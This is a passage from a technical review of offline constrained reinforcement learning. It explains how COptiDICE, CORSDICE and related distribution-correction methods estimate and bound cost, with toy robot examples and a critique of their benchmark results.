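| Vigorous | 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 25% |

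The new policy's average cost is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5, exactly 0.2.

The penalty also stabilises λ. Without it, the two strides are equally good at λ = 2.5. As λ rises past that value, the best policy switches abruptly from always taking the vigorous stride, with a cost of 0.5, to always taking the gentle one, with a cost of 0.1. A method that adjusts λ step by step can therefore swing between the two. With α = 0.1, the vigorous stride's share falls gradually from 50% to zero as λ rises from 2.5 to 3.

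### One loss instead of an actor and two critics

Lagrangian actor-critic methods train critics, a policy and λ on different objectives, whereas in COptiDICE ν and λ minimise the same function. The policy is derived from the final weights but does not affect them, so it can also be trained at the same time as ν and λ.

The optimisation never evaluates an action that the policy proposes. It computes e from a logged state, action, reward and cost, and from ν at the logged next state. An action that no robot tried, such as a sharp knee torque, therefore can't enter a training target. ν can still be wrong, since it is a learned prediction.

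The derivation assumes that the data cover every state-action pair. Lee and colleagues show that when they don't, the same equations give the solution to a reduced problem that contains only the logged pairs. COptiDICE therefore leaves out unseen actions, whereas CPQ assigns them a high cost.

The weights also provide the cost estimate. The slope of the loss with respect to λ is

ĉ − E_D[w(s,a) · C(s,a)]

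so λ rises when the weighted average of recorded costs exceeds the budget. This average is a form of off-policy evaluation. In the two-stride example the log averages 0.3 per step, and the weights bring the estimate down to 0.2.

In the OptiDICE paper, Lee and colleagues illustrated the reweighting with a maze of four rooms. The log held 50 episodes from a policy that mixed optimal and random moves equally, and multiplying the logged frequencies by w gave a near-optimal policy. However, *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OptiDICE lags behind value-based methods in large continuous domains, and that researchers have tried semi-gradient variants to improve its performance.

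### Staying near the data does not raise the cost estimate

COptiDICE has two settings for pessimism. The first, the weight α on the divergence penalty, keeps w close to 1, so the policy stays near the data and its estimates don't depend on a few heavily weighted steps. The second, ε, determines how far the method raises the cost estimate above the weighted average.

A larger α cannot replace a larger ε. In the two-stride example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 leaves the policy unchanged at 75% gentle and 25% vigorous. The budget still binds, and only λ changes, rising from 2.75 to 5. If the data come from a policy that exceeded its budget, staying close to them can even make the learned policy less safe.

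COptiDICE penalises divergence instead of limiting it, which avoids the conflict that Xu and colleagues saw between a divergence limit and a cost budget. However, a large ε can push the upper bound on cost above ĉ even for the lowest-cost policy that the data support. In that case, λ keeps rising and reward loses its influence.

### Raising the cost by reweighting the log

To get the upper bound, COptiDICE holds w fixed and looks for the least favourable version of the dataset that is still plausible. A sample x consists of a start state s₀ and a logged transition from s to s′ under action a. The method chooses new probabilities p̃ for the samples:

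maximise over p̃:  E_p̃[w(s,a) · C(s,a)]

subject to KL(p̃‖d^D) ≤ ε, and to the flow constraint with p̃ · w in place of d

The KL limit keeps p̃ close to the log, and the flow constraint rules out visits that no robot could make, such as frequent visits to a dangerous state without the steps that lead there.

Leave out the flow constraint for a moment and set w = 1, so that the new policy behaves like the data. Suppose that 10% of the samples cost 1 and the rest cost 0. The bound then depends on ε as follows:

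| ε | Factor for a sample that costs 1 | Factor for a sample that costs 0 | Upper bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.45 | 0.95 | 0.145 |
| 0.05 | 2.07 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 3.32 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

The plain cost estimate of 0.10 is below the budget of 0.15. At ε = 0.05, the upper bound is about 0.21, which exceeds the budget, so λ starts to rise. The bound would fit the budget only if no more than about 6% of the samples had a cost of 1.

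For small ε, the rise is roughly √(2ε) times the standard deviation of w · C across the samples. The margin is therefore wide when costs are rare and large, or when a policy's cost estimate depends on a few heavily weighted high-cost steps. But reweighting can't add costs that are missing from the log, so if every logged cost is zero, the bound is zero for any ε.

The algorithm doesn't search over p̃ directly. Lee and colleagues use the same Lagrangian technique as before, with a multiplier τ for the KL limit and a multiplier χ(s) for each state's flow constraint, and arrive at another minimisation over logged samples:

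minimise over τ ≥ 0 and χ:  τ · log E_D[exp(g(x)/τ)] + τε

where g(x) = w(s,a) · (C(s,a) + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀)

Each sample's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(g(x)/τ). In the example with ε = 0.05, τ is 1.17, so the factor for a sample with cost 1 is exp(1/1.17), or about 2.35, times the factor for a sample with cost 0.

COptiDICE uses the result in only one place, the update of λ, which now compares the upper bound with ĉ. Each round of training takes one gradient step on each of the following:

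1. ν, on the original loss with the current λ
2. τ and χ, on the loss for the upper bound
3. λ, upwards if the bound exceeds ĉ and downwards if it doesn't
4. the policy, on the weighted log

Unlike the version without the bound, the complete method is not a single convex minimisation, because its update of λ doesn't follow the slope of the loss for ν.

The bound also can't change which steps count as costly, because the advantage e still contains the recorded costs, not the reweighted ones. If training converges exactly, any policy that COptiDICE returns is one that the plain version would have returned under some tighter budget. The bound adds a rule for how much to tighten the budget, given the data and the weights. Lee and colleagues don't compare this rule with lowering the budget by a fixed amount, a comparison that would show how much the rule helps.

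### What COptiDICE drops from CoinDICE

The reweighting comes from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which computes a confidence interval for the value of a given policy. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the dataset many times and repeats the evaluation on each resampled dataset. CoinDICE instead solves two optimisation problems, one for each end of the interval.

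CoinDICE fixes the policy and, for every candidate p̃, finds the w that gives the policy's visit frequencies under the reweighted data. This requires a maximisation over w outside the minimisation over the multipliers. COptiDICE already has a w from its policy optimisation, so it keeps that w and solves only the inner minimisation.

The shortcut changes what the bound measures. In the two-stride robot example, suppose w is 1.5 for the gentle stride and 0.5 for the vigorous one. Because there is only one state, the flow constraint requires the average of w under p̃ to be 1. If p is the gentle stride's probability under p̃, then 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 1, so p must be one half. This leaves only one possible reweighting, so the bound equals the plain estimate of 0.2, however large ε is.

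If w = 1 for both strides, the policy takes each half the time, at an average cost of 0.3. The flow constraint then holds for any p, and with ε = 0.05 the bound rises to 0.36. The policy's cost is equally certain in both cases, because each stride's cost never varies, and CoinDICE would return the exact cost in each. COptiDICE's bound depends partly on which reweightings the constraints allow, including some that amount to a different policy.

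This toy problem is extreme. A real log contains far more kinds of sample, so the reweighting has more freedom. If the vigorous stride had a cost of 0.3 on some logged steps and 0.7 on others, p̃ could also put more weight on the higher-cost records without disturbing the flow, because all the records of that stride have the same w. The bound ought to cover this kind of uncertainty.

The shortcut also removes the confidence level. Dai and colleagues prove that their interval approaches its intended coverage as the number of samples n grows, provided the samples are independent and the radius of the divergence ball is ξ/n. For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, a quantile of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. Lee and colleagues repeat this formula for ε, but Dai and colleagues define their KL divergence with an extra factor of 2, so with the standard KL divergence the radius should be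 ξ/(2n). With this corrected radius, ε = 0.05 corresponds to a 95% interval from about 38 independent samples.

COptiDICE requires the user to choose ε by hand. The tests on small problems used ε = 0.1/N, where N is the number of trajectories. This gives a margin of about 0.45 standard errors if each trajectory counts as one independent sample, or about 3.2 if each step does and a trajectory has 50 steps. The true figure presumably lies in between, but the method doesn't determine where.

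Even a correct interval would not reliably bound the cost of COptiDICE's policy, because the interval applies to a policy chosen before looking at the data. COptiDICE chooses its policy using the same samples that produce the bound, so it favours policies whose cost looks lower in those samples than it really is. This is the winner's curse again, applied to whole policies. Polosky (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, claims a stronger guarantee for a rival method, with confidence bounds on a policy's cost that hold for finite datasets.

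Learned networks add another source of error. Dai and colleagues found that coverage was close to the intended level in small problems but worse on Reacher, a simulated arm that required a neural network. They suspect that training didn't reach the optimum.

### Turning the weights into a policy

The weights show which logged steps to favour, but a robot needs a rule for choosing actions. In a tabular problem, dividing d(s,a) by the total frequency of the state gives the policy directly. For continuous actions that total is intractable, so COptiDICE trains the policy by weighted behaviour cloning:

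maximise over π:  E_D[w(s,a) · log π(a|s)]

This is ordinary imitation, except that a step with w = 3 counts three times and a step with w = 0 doesn't count. The policy network outputs a mixture of five Gaussians, so it can represent a gentle and a vigorous stride separately instead of averaging them.

In the OptiDICE paper, Lee and colleagues had rejected this technique, writing that it "does not work well in practice". When the new policy differs greatly from the data, most weights are near zero and the network learns from only a small part of the log. They used an information projection instead, which trains the policy in every logged state:

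maximise over π:  E[log w(s,a)] − KL(π‖πβ), with s from the data and a from π

The projection uses all the states, but it needs a model of the behaviour policy and a network that predicts w for actions from the new policy. Some of those actions may be out-of-distribution, which brings back a mild form of the problem that DICE was meant to remove. Weighted cloning avoids this problem but uses less data.

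Kim and colleagues describe a more severe version of the data shortage, in which the solution gives zero weight to every action logged in some state, so the policy learns nothing there from cloning. Whether this can happen depends on f, and with the quadratic f it happens easily. For its continuous tasks, COptiDICE uses a different f, which makes the weight exp(e/α) when the advantage e is negative. At α = 0.1, an advantage of −0.2 gives a weight of 0.14 instead of 0, but an advantage of −1 gives only 0.00005, which is still almost zero.

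The cost bound applies only to the weights, not to the cloned network. If cloning makes the policy less precise in a state where small differences in torque matter, the training objective does not account for the extra cost.

### Bias from single samples and small batches

Two steps in the practical algorithm replace an exact average with a sample inside a nonlinear function, and both introduce bias.

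The first concerns the advantage, which should average ν over all possible next states. The log usually contains only one next state per step, so the algorithm uses that one. Suppose an action leads to a good state or a bad one with equal probability, and the single-sample advantages are 0.2 and −0.2. The true advantage is 0, so w should be 1. With α = 0.1 and the quadratic f, a step that reaches the good state gets a weight of 3 and a step that reaches the bad one gets 0, so the average weight is 1.5. The weighted log then describes a robot that reaches the good state more often than any policy could make it, which biases the cost estimate.

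Lee and colleagues showed for OptiDICE that the sampled loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, and that the two are equal when transitions are deterministic. COptiDICE's continuous tests use a deterministic simulator, so they don't expose this bias, but tests on a road with other drivers would.

The second bias comes from the logarithm in the loss for the upper bound. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of a mini-batch average is too low on average, which tends to make the bound less pessimistic than intended. The bias can be small. In the example with 10% costly samples and ε = 0.05, with τ held fixed, the estimate is too low by about 0.007 on average with batches of 10, and by less than 0.0001 with the batches of 1,024 that Lee and colleagues used. The bias grows when a few samples with very large weights dominate the average, since most batches then miss them. Lee and colleagues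 acknowledge the bias and report that the approximation worked well in practice.

### Ten thousand random problems

The clearest test of the bound uses random CMDPs small enough that the true cost of any policy can be calculated. Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 of them, each with 50 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. The cost limit was 0.10 per step. One action always had zero cost, so that some policy always met the limit, and the others had random costs, mostly near 0 or 1. The only reward was in the state hardest to reach.

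For each problem, the dataset held between 10 and 2,000 trajectories from a policy built to have a cost of either 0.09, just within the budget, or 0.11, just over it. The experiments compared COptiDICE with a version of itself without the upper bound, behaviour cloning and two other methods. One of these two estimated the transition probabilities from the dataset and solved the resulting CMDP as if the estimates were exact. The other, C-SPIBB, adds a Lagrange multiplier to a method that departs from the data-collecting policy only where it has enough observations.

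| Method | Data policy costs 0.09 | Data policy costs 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model, solved as exact | Severe violations with little data, and no gain in reward | Severe violations |
| C-SPIBB | Steady gains in reward, fewer violations | Severe violations |
| COptiDICE without the bound | Steady gains in reward, fewer violations | Severe violations |
| COptiDICE | Much stricter control of cost, with more reward than the first two methods | Generally within budget, with less reward when data are scarce |

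The two versions of COptiDICE differ only in the bound, so the last two rows isolate its effect. They also show that a penalty on divergence isn't enough to satisfy the constraint. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.11 to the pull towards a data policy that violates the constraint. I suspect that estimation error matters more, because the plain version also has to bring its estimated cost down to the budget of 0.10, where any underestimate puts the true cost over budget.

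The results are averages over the 10,000 problems, so they show that the bound stops policies from exceeding the cost limit on average, but not how often an individual policy still exceeds it.

COptiDICE kept its advantage when Lee and colleagues varied the set-up. With the same data and budgets from 0.08 to 0.12, it stayed robust, while the other methods failed mostly at the lower budgets. Mixing trajectories from the two data policies 80 to 20 or 20 to 80 gave the same pattern as using one policy alone.

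Another experiment restricted which actions the data policy could take. When the log contained only the free action, no method could improve on the data, because there were no other actions to reweight towards. With two or three actions, improvement was possible again, and the gains grew with the number of actions.

### Four simulated robots

The continuous tests use four simulated control tasks with added safety constraints from the Real-World RL suite: a cart that swings up a pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each step that breaks the task's constraint, such as a limit on the speed of a joint, has a cost of 1. The upper bound on cost was 0.1 per step for the cart and the walker and 0.3 for the other two.

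Lee and colleagues trained an online constrained algorithm with various cost limits, saved its policies at regular intervals and used them to generate the data. They assembled datasets of 1,000 or 5,000 episodes in which a chosen share of trajectories satisfied the constraint. Safe trajectories tended to have low reward and unsafe ones high reward. They compared COptiDICE with behaviour cloning, critic-regularized regression (CRR), which ignores cost, and C-CRR, which adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier.

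When 80% of the trajectories were safe, cloning generally met the budget but got little reward. CRR got much more reward but did not reliably meet the budget. On the three walking tasks, C-CRR had a lower cost than cloning but also a clearly lower reward. COptiDICE frequently exceeded the budget without the bound. With the bound, it got significantly more reward than cloning and met the budget more reliably than the other methods that improved on the data. Larger values of ε made it more cautious, as intended.

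Only the walker was tested with other mixtures, at 50% and 20% safe trajectories. More unsafe data raised both reward and cost for every method. When most trajectories were unsafe, the plain version violated the constraint severely, and the full version was more robust. Because the full version's cost still rose, a value of ε that works for one dataset may be too small for another.

These tests are smaller than the tabular ones, with five runs per setting. Tuning may also have helped the results, since Lee and colleagues searched over three values of α for each task. Someone with only logged data can't run the policies to rank these values. The comparison also lacks CPQ, which appeared at about the same time.

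## Why faster distribution-correction methods misjudge cost, and how CORSDICE corrects them

OptiDICE and its constrained version, COptiDICE, are rather poor at learning to collect reward on large tasks. Changing the gradient largely fixes this, but the policy's cost can no longer be calculated from the resulting weights. In 2025, Kim and colleagues explained why and proposed CORSDICE, which keeps the faster learning and works out the missing part of the weights separately.

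### Treating the next state's value as a fixed number

Leaving cost aside for the moment, OptiDICE trains its state values ν on this loss:

minimise over ν:  (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀)] + α · E_D[h(e/α)], with e = r + γν(s′) − ν(s)

Here h is the function that remains after substituting the best weight w, and its slope is w itself.

The value function appears twice in e, at the current state and at the next one, and the full gradient includes both terms. Consecutive states of a walking robot are almost identical inputs to a network, so an update tends to move both values together. If both rise by 1, e falls by only 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and training makes little progress. ODICE, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues compare, is based on the claim that the two parts of the gradient can cancel.

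A semi-gradient method ignores the part that runs through ν(s′), much as a Bellman update treats its target as fixed. It also replaces the start states s₀ with states from the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues call their version SemiDICE. It has a second network, Q, and two losses:

minimise over ν:  E_D[ν(s) + α · h((Q(s,a) − ν(s))/α)]

minimise over Q:  E_D[(r + γν(s′) − Q(s,a))²]

The second network also removes one of the biases in COptiDICE. It estimates the average over possible next states through squared-error regression, where a single sample per step does no harm, instead of inside the curved function h. Not every later method does this. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication of a DICE method for several competing rewards, reports that the method's code uses the single logged next state where the equations require an average. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline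 RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) trains an extra network to average e before computing the policy's weights, but still trains ν on single samples inside a curved function.

The gain in reward is large. Kim and colleagues tested the methods on D4RL, a benchmark without costs, using data from the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots. The average scores over the three robots were:

| Data | OptiDICE | SemiDICE | ODICE |
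|---|---|---|---|
| From a half-trained policy | 53.4 | 64.8 | 72.8 |
| Everything logged while training that policy | 23.2 | 56.8 | 75.8 |
| Half-trained and expert policies mixed | 71.7 | 104.1 | 104.9 |

ODICE keeps only the part of the next-state gradient that is perpendicular to the current-state gradient. It scored highest, so discarding the next-state gradient entirely may be unnecessary. All three methods used fixed settings, and OptiDICE might have done better if tuned separately. In small random problems with well-chosen settings, the methods did not differ significantly, which suggests that the advantage comes from training large networks rather than from a better objective.

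### Weights that correct the actions but not the states

In OptiDICE, ν(s) is the multiplier that enforces the flow constraint in state s. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to ν(s) to zero gives

Σ w(s,a)d^D(s,a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ · (weighted arrivals in s)

where the sum runs over the actions in s. The arrivals come from the gradient through ν(s′). Without that gradient, the condition becomes

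Σ w(s,a)d^D(s,a) = d^D(s)

Dividing by d^D(s) shows that the weights in every state average 1 under the behaviour policy. They change the action probabilities within each state but keep the state frequencies of the dataset. The weights are therefore the policy correction π(a|s)/πβ(a|s), not the stationary distribution correction d(s,a)/d^D(s,a).

Kim and colleagues show that ignoring the gradient of ν(s′), both in the first term of the loss and inside h, breaks the flow constraint. The other change, replacing the start states, does not break it by itself if the logged runs start where the new policy's runs will start, because the first term of OptiDICE's loss then equals E_D[ν(s) − γν(s′)] exactly.

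Consider a robot with two states. It starts every run on firm ground, at zero cost. A gentle stride keeps it there, and a vigorous stride takes it onto loose gravel, where a step costs 1 before it returns to firm ground. The behaviour policy chose the vigorous stride 10% of the time and the new policy chooses it 50% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the visit frequencies are:

| State | Data | New policy | Policy ÷ data |
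|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | 0.910 | 0.669 | 0.74 |
| Gravel | 0.090 | 0.331 | 3.68 |

SemiDICE's weights are 0.56 for the gentle stride, 5 for the vigorous one and 1 for the only action on gravel. The weighted average of the logged costs is therefore 0.090 × 1 × 1 = 0.090, while the policy's true cost is 0.331. If the budget is 0.2 per step, the estimate is less than half the budget, but the true cost exceeds it by 66%.

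The estimate of 0.090 is the cost of the data. Whenever cost depends only on the state, the action weights average out and every policy gets the same estimate, so updates to the multiplier λ don't depend on the policy. If the data's cost is below the budget, λ falls to zero and cost no longer affects training. If the budget were 0.05, λ would keep rising, even after the robot had given up the vigorous stride and reached a true cost of zero.

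The estimates are a little better for costs that depend on the action. If the vigorous stride had a cost of 1 and the gravel had none, the estimate would be 0.455 and the true cost 0.334. This estimate changes with the policy, but it is more than a third too high because it is calculated as if the robot were on firm ground as often as in the log. Since estimates can be too high or too low, adding a fixed margin wouldn't reliably correct them. Costs for collisions and excessive speed depend mostly on the robot's state, so they are more like the gravel cost than the stride cost.

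Reward learning still produces the right policy when the visit frequencies are wrong, because weighted behaviour cloning needs only the relative weights within a state. On firm ground, for example, 90% of the logged strides are gentle, with weight 0.56, and 10% are vigorous, with weight 5, which gives the intended 50:50 mixture.

The other semi-gradient methods have the same fault. In f-DVL, a setting β balances the two terms of the loss, and the weights in each state average (1 − β)/β instead of 1. At β = 0.8 the average is a quarter, so the estimated cost in the gravel example would shrink further, to about 0.023. ODICE's weights are generally neither kind of correction. Kim and colleagues checked this on 300 random problems with 30 states and four actions each. Only OptiDICE and their own correction, described below, satisfied the flow constraint.

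They also find that SemiDICE approximately solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty at every step for choosing actions differently from the behaviour policy. This makes it similar to SQL and XQL, two offline methods developed without reference to visit frequencies. The similarity may explain why SemiDICE does well on reward, and it also explains why SemiDICE should not be expected to produce a visit ratio.

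### States in which OptiDICE learns no action

Apart from cancellation, the full gradient has another drawback. It can give zero weight to every logged action in a state, so cloning learns nothing there. This happens in states that the optimal policy never visits. For example, if the robot always takes the gentle stride, it never reaches the gravel, so the correct visit frequency there is zero.

This becomes a problem when the deployed robot departs from the optimal policy. A small error in copying that policy, or a push, can put the robot on the gravel, where the network's output depends on whatever it learned for other states. Kim and colleagues show a grid world in which OptiDICE leaves some cells without a defined action. Earlier algorithms either choose at random in such states or skip them in training, which wastes the data collected there.

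SemiDICE can't give every action in a state zero weight, because the weights in each state average 1. The gravel therefore keeps its full share of the training signal, and the robot learns the best logged way to leave it even if the policy should never go there.

Kim and colleagues give this as another reason for SemiDICE's better scores. The argument is sound for an f that allows zero weights, but they don't count how many states lose their signal in the robot datasets, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in scores this explains.

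### Recovering how often the policy visits each state

A stationary correction is the product of a state ratio and an action ratio:

w(s,a) = w(s) · w(a|s)

SemiDICE supplies w(a|s). CORSDICE finds w(s) from the flow equations, which relate the visits to each state to the visits to the states before it:

w(s′)d^D(s′) = (1 − γ)p₀(s′) + γ · Σ w(s)w(a|s)d^D(s,a)T(s′|s,a)

For gravel, the equation is w(gravel) × 0.090 = 0.99 × w(firm) × 0.910 × 0.1 × 5, so the state ratio for gravel must be five times the ratio for firm ground. Since the new frequencies must sum to 1, the ratios are 3.68 for gravel and 0.74 for firm ground, as in the table. Multiplying the logged cost on gravel by 3.68 gives 0.331, the true cost, and λ starts to rise.

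A real log has no short list of states and no transition table, so CORSDICE turns the equations into a loss. Among all state ratios that satisfy them, it asks for the one with the smallest f-divergence from the data. Only one solution exists, so the divergence term can't change the answer. It merely makes the problem convex, so that the same Lagrangian technique as in OptiDICE applies, this time with a multiplier μ(s) for each state:

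minimise over μ:  (1 − γ) · E[μ(s₀)] + E_D[h(x(s))]

where x(s) is the average of w(a|s) · (γμ(s′) − μ(s)) over the logged actions and next states

The average x(s) is again inside h, so replacing it with a single sample introduces bias. This bias is more harmful than the one in COptiDICE, which disappears when transitions are deterministic. It remains here even then, because a log of continuous states usually contains only one action per state. In the gravel example, with a quadratic f and the exact μ, the single-sample version would give firm ground an average weight of 1.25 instead of 0.74, although the transitions are deterministic.

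CORSDICE therefore trains another network, A(s), to predict x(s) by squared error, and uses the prediction in its place. Kim and colleagues prove that this leads to the same optimal μ, provided that A(s) is exact. Each training round then updates the following:

1. ν and Q, on the penalised reward r − λc, which gives w(a|s)
2. A and μ, which give w(s)
3. λ, upwards if the average of w(s) · w(a|s) · c over the log exceeds the per-step budget ĉ, and downwards if it doesn't
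4. the policy, by weighted cloning with w(a|s) alone

The state ratio affects the policy only through λ. A state with w(s) = 0 drops out of the cost estimate but stays in the cloning loss, so CORSDICE gets a valid cost estimate without losing the training signal in unvisited states. The extra networks make training more complex, but it is still fairly quick, with one agent taking about 200 seconds for a million updates on a single graphics card.

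### How far the estimates improve

To test the correction by itself, Kim and colleagues trained SemiDICE policies on D4RL data and compared the estimated returns with the average discounted returns of the policies in the simulator. The root mean square errors were:

| Robot | Action ratio only (SemiDICE) | Action ratio × state ratio (CORSDICE's correction) | DualDICE | IHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
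| Hopper | 90.62 | 20.70 | 58.08 | 78.61 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.58 | 26.44 | 162.81 | 57.92 |
| Walker2d | 111.63 | 9.20 | 20.53 | 90.01 |

The state ratio cut the error by 77%, 70% and 92%. DualDICE and IHOPE are established policy evaluation methods. DualDICE applies a learned function to actions proposed by the new policy, some of which may not be in the data. CORSDICE's correction uses only logged actions. IHOPE, like CORSDICE, starts from the action ratio, but it trains against an adversarial discriminator, which tends to be less stable.

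These errors are in reward estimates, because D4RL has no costs. The experiment shows that the recovered ratios are much better, but any improvement in cost estimates has to be inferred. That inference is reasonable, since the same ratios multiply both reward and cost. It is weaker when costs are rare, because a few misjudged states can dominate the total, whereas a walking reward accrues at every step.

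Kim and colleagues also write that a constrained SemiDICE without the state ratio "completely fails to satisfy the cost constraint". They cite the return errors above as evidence, rather than measured costs, but the gravel example still makes the claim plausible.

### COptiDICE and CORSDICE on the DSRL benchmark

Kim and colleagues then ran CORSDICE and several baselines on all 38 DSRL tasks, with the benchmark's three budgets, five random seeds and a million training steps. Each cell shows the average normalized reward, then the average normalized cost:

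| Simulator | BC-All | BC-Safe | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.47 / 2.36 | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.69 / 1.35 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
| MetaDrive | 0.56 / 1.41 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.62 / 0.85 |

COptiDICE kept its average cost below the budget in 12 of the 38 tasks, while CORSDICE did so in all of them. COptiDICE did even worse in the benchmark's original experiments, where it was trained for a tenth as many steps. Its average cost was more than 2.5 times the budget in every simulator, and it stayed below the budget in only eight tasks.

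COptiDICE often looks like plain behaviour cloning. In 15 of the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks, its reward is within 0.03 of BC-All's, and the costs can be just as close:

| Task | BC-All, reward / cost | COptiDICE, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 0.14 / 1.01 | 0.15 / 1.00 |
| PointButton2 | 0.26 / 1.62 | 0.26 / 1.61 |
| CarPush1 | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.56 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.72 / 5.32 | 0.71 / 4.91 |

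A large divergence penalty would produce this resemblance to cloning. With α = 100 and the quadratic f, an advantage of 2 raises a step's weight only from 1 to 1.02, so weighted cloning is nearly the same as cloning. The search covered α from 0.001 to 100, so such settings were available. But COptiDICE did differ from BC-All on the Hopper velocity task, where its reward was within 0.01 of BC-All's and its cost was less than half as high (1.60 against 3.78).

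BC-Safe provides the more demanding comparison for CORSDICE. CORSDICE earned more reward in 29 tasks, the same in three and less in six, and BC-Safe exceeded the budget in eight tasks. CORSDICE has therefore learned something that copying safe runs can't provide, most clearly in driving. On the Swimmer velocity task, however, it scored 0.09 and BC-Safe scored 0.47, with both within budget.

The claim that CORSDICE met the budget in every task is much weaker than it seems, because Kim and colleagues used the simulator to choose which results to report. For each method, they tried several settings and reported the highest return among those that turned out safe, or the least unsafe setting if none did. If a method had five settings, each with an independent 50% chance of meeting the budget, at least one would be safe in 97% of tasks. Real settings aren't independent, but this selection clearly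 makes methods look safer. A plant operator who has only a log can't select policies this way.

Selecting the highest return among safe settings also favours policies whose costs are close to the limit, and ten of CORSDICE's 38 average costs lie between 0.90 and 0.99. The baselines had the same search budget and selection rule, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute result. COptiDICE was safe in 12 of the 38 tasks.

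Converting DSRL's undiscounted budgets into discounted ones adds another error to both methods, because Kim and colleagues assume that cost accrues evenly over the episode. Under that assumption, a budget of 20 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted total of about 2. A robot that incurs a cost of 40, twice the real budget, spread over the second half of the episode has a discounted total of only about 0.05, so it would pass easily even with a perfect state ratio.

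### A diffusion model in place of the cloned policy

Kim and colleagues also combined the method with a diffusion model, which generates an action by removing noise in many small steps and can imitate complicated behaviour. The model first learns to imitate the actions in the dataset. At deployment, w(a|s) guides the denoising steps towards favoured actions, and the robot takes the sampled action with the highest Q.

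This version, D-CORSDICE, met the cost budget on all 26 tasks under tighter budgets of 10 for the harder SafetyGymnasium tasks and 5 for the rest. FISOR, whose figures come from its own paper, also met them all. D-CORSDICE's average reward was 0.29 in SafetyGymnasium, 0.47 in BulletSafetyGym and 0.43 in MetaDrive, against 0.30, 0.39 and 0.36 for FISOR. An unguided diffusion clone exceeded its budget by a factor of 6 to 11 on average, so the guidance matters.

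But the last step changes the policy after CORSDICE has estimated its cost. The state ratio is calculated for a policy that samples actions in proportion to w(a|s) · πβ(a|s). A robot that draws up to 128 actions and always takes the one with the highest Q follows a different policy and visits different states. Since Q is computed from the reward minus λc, the choice still takes cost into account, but the constraint no longer applies to the policy the robot runs.

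### Better accuracy without a safety margin

CORSDICE adjusts λ using a point estimate of the cost, not an upper bound, and has no counterpart to COptiDICE's ε. Because the method adds no pessimism about cost, any improvement in safety must come from the accuracy of that estimate and from the selection of results.

CORSDICE is still subject to the winner's curse because, like COptiDICE, it chooses the policy and estimates its cost from the same log. The state ratio can also magnify chance errors. If the average logged cost on gravel is too low by 0.1, the estimate for the behaviour policy is off by 0.009, but the estimate for the new policy is off by 0.033, because each visit to the gravel counts 3.68 times. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of such ratios across several sciences, reports that when the two sets of visits barely overlap, the estimated ratio has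 a large variance, and limiting the ratio introduces a bias that becomes the main error.

Lee and colleagues' upper bound would reflect this, since it widens when a few heavily weighted samples account for most of the cost. There is no obvious obstacle to using it with CORSDICE, because the bound requires only a fixed set of weights, and CORSDICE's product of ratios satisfies the flow equations that the bound assumes. Kim and colleagues don't try this combination. They also present COptiDICE only with the plain estimate, so the DSRL comparison probably provides little evidence of what the bound would have added.

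### Later distribution-correction methods

Work from 2026 still uses visit ratios but has not settled how well they control cost. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) derives its ratio from the same kind of flow identity and states that this requires the policy to visit only state-action pairs that the data distribution covers. If a pair has zero probability in the data, multiplying by any ratio still gives zero. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which takes a different approach based on reachable states, states that DICE methods such as COptiDICE have not performed strongly on earlier benchmarks.

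One recent design avoids the cost estimate altogether. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, assume that nobody has written down a reward or a cost, and that two experts have instead supplied demonstrations, one careful and one effective but sometimes unsafe. A third, unlabelled set shows how the environment responds. The method looks for visit frequencies as close as possible to those of the effective expert, subject to a limit on where the policy may go:

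Σ 1(s,a) · d(s,a) = 1

The indicator 1(s,a) is 1 for pairs that the careful expert could have produced and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all pairs. COptiDICE's divergence penalty pulls the policy towards the frequencies in the data, including inefficient habits. The indicator constraint restricts only which actions the policy may take, not how often it takes them. A slow but safe demonstration can therefore make a route available that the policy then uses at every opportunity.

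Its multiplier raises the weight of every pair inside the safe region by a factor of exp(λ), or about 20 at λ = 3. The method never sums costs, so it can't misjudge them the way SemiDICE does. The risk lies instead in the classifier that decides which pairs count as safe. Seo and colleagues prove that the ideal solution avoids unsafe regions with high probability, but only if it satisfies the constraint exactly.

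Seo and colleagues also ran a new test of COptiDICE, with true rewards and costs, on re-curated versions of the 38 DSRL datasets, and it exceeded the budget in 19 of them. DexDICE exceeded it in two, after they had used the simulator results to pick the best threshold for each task. The test isn't entirely independent, because Jongmin Lee is an author of COptiDICE, CORSDICE and DexDICE. They didn't include CORSDICE, for which independent results still seem to be missing.

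## When pessimism fails: lost reward and broken budgets under poor data coverage

On the 38-task DSRL benchmark, CPQ greatly exceeds the budget on many navigation tasks, while on the driving tasks it stays within the budget but earns less reward than the worst recorded episode. Neither a larger nor a smaller safety margin would fix both failures, so the size of the margin can't be the whole problem.

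### CPQ and BC-Safe on the same tasks

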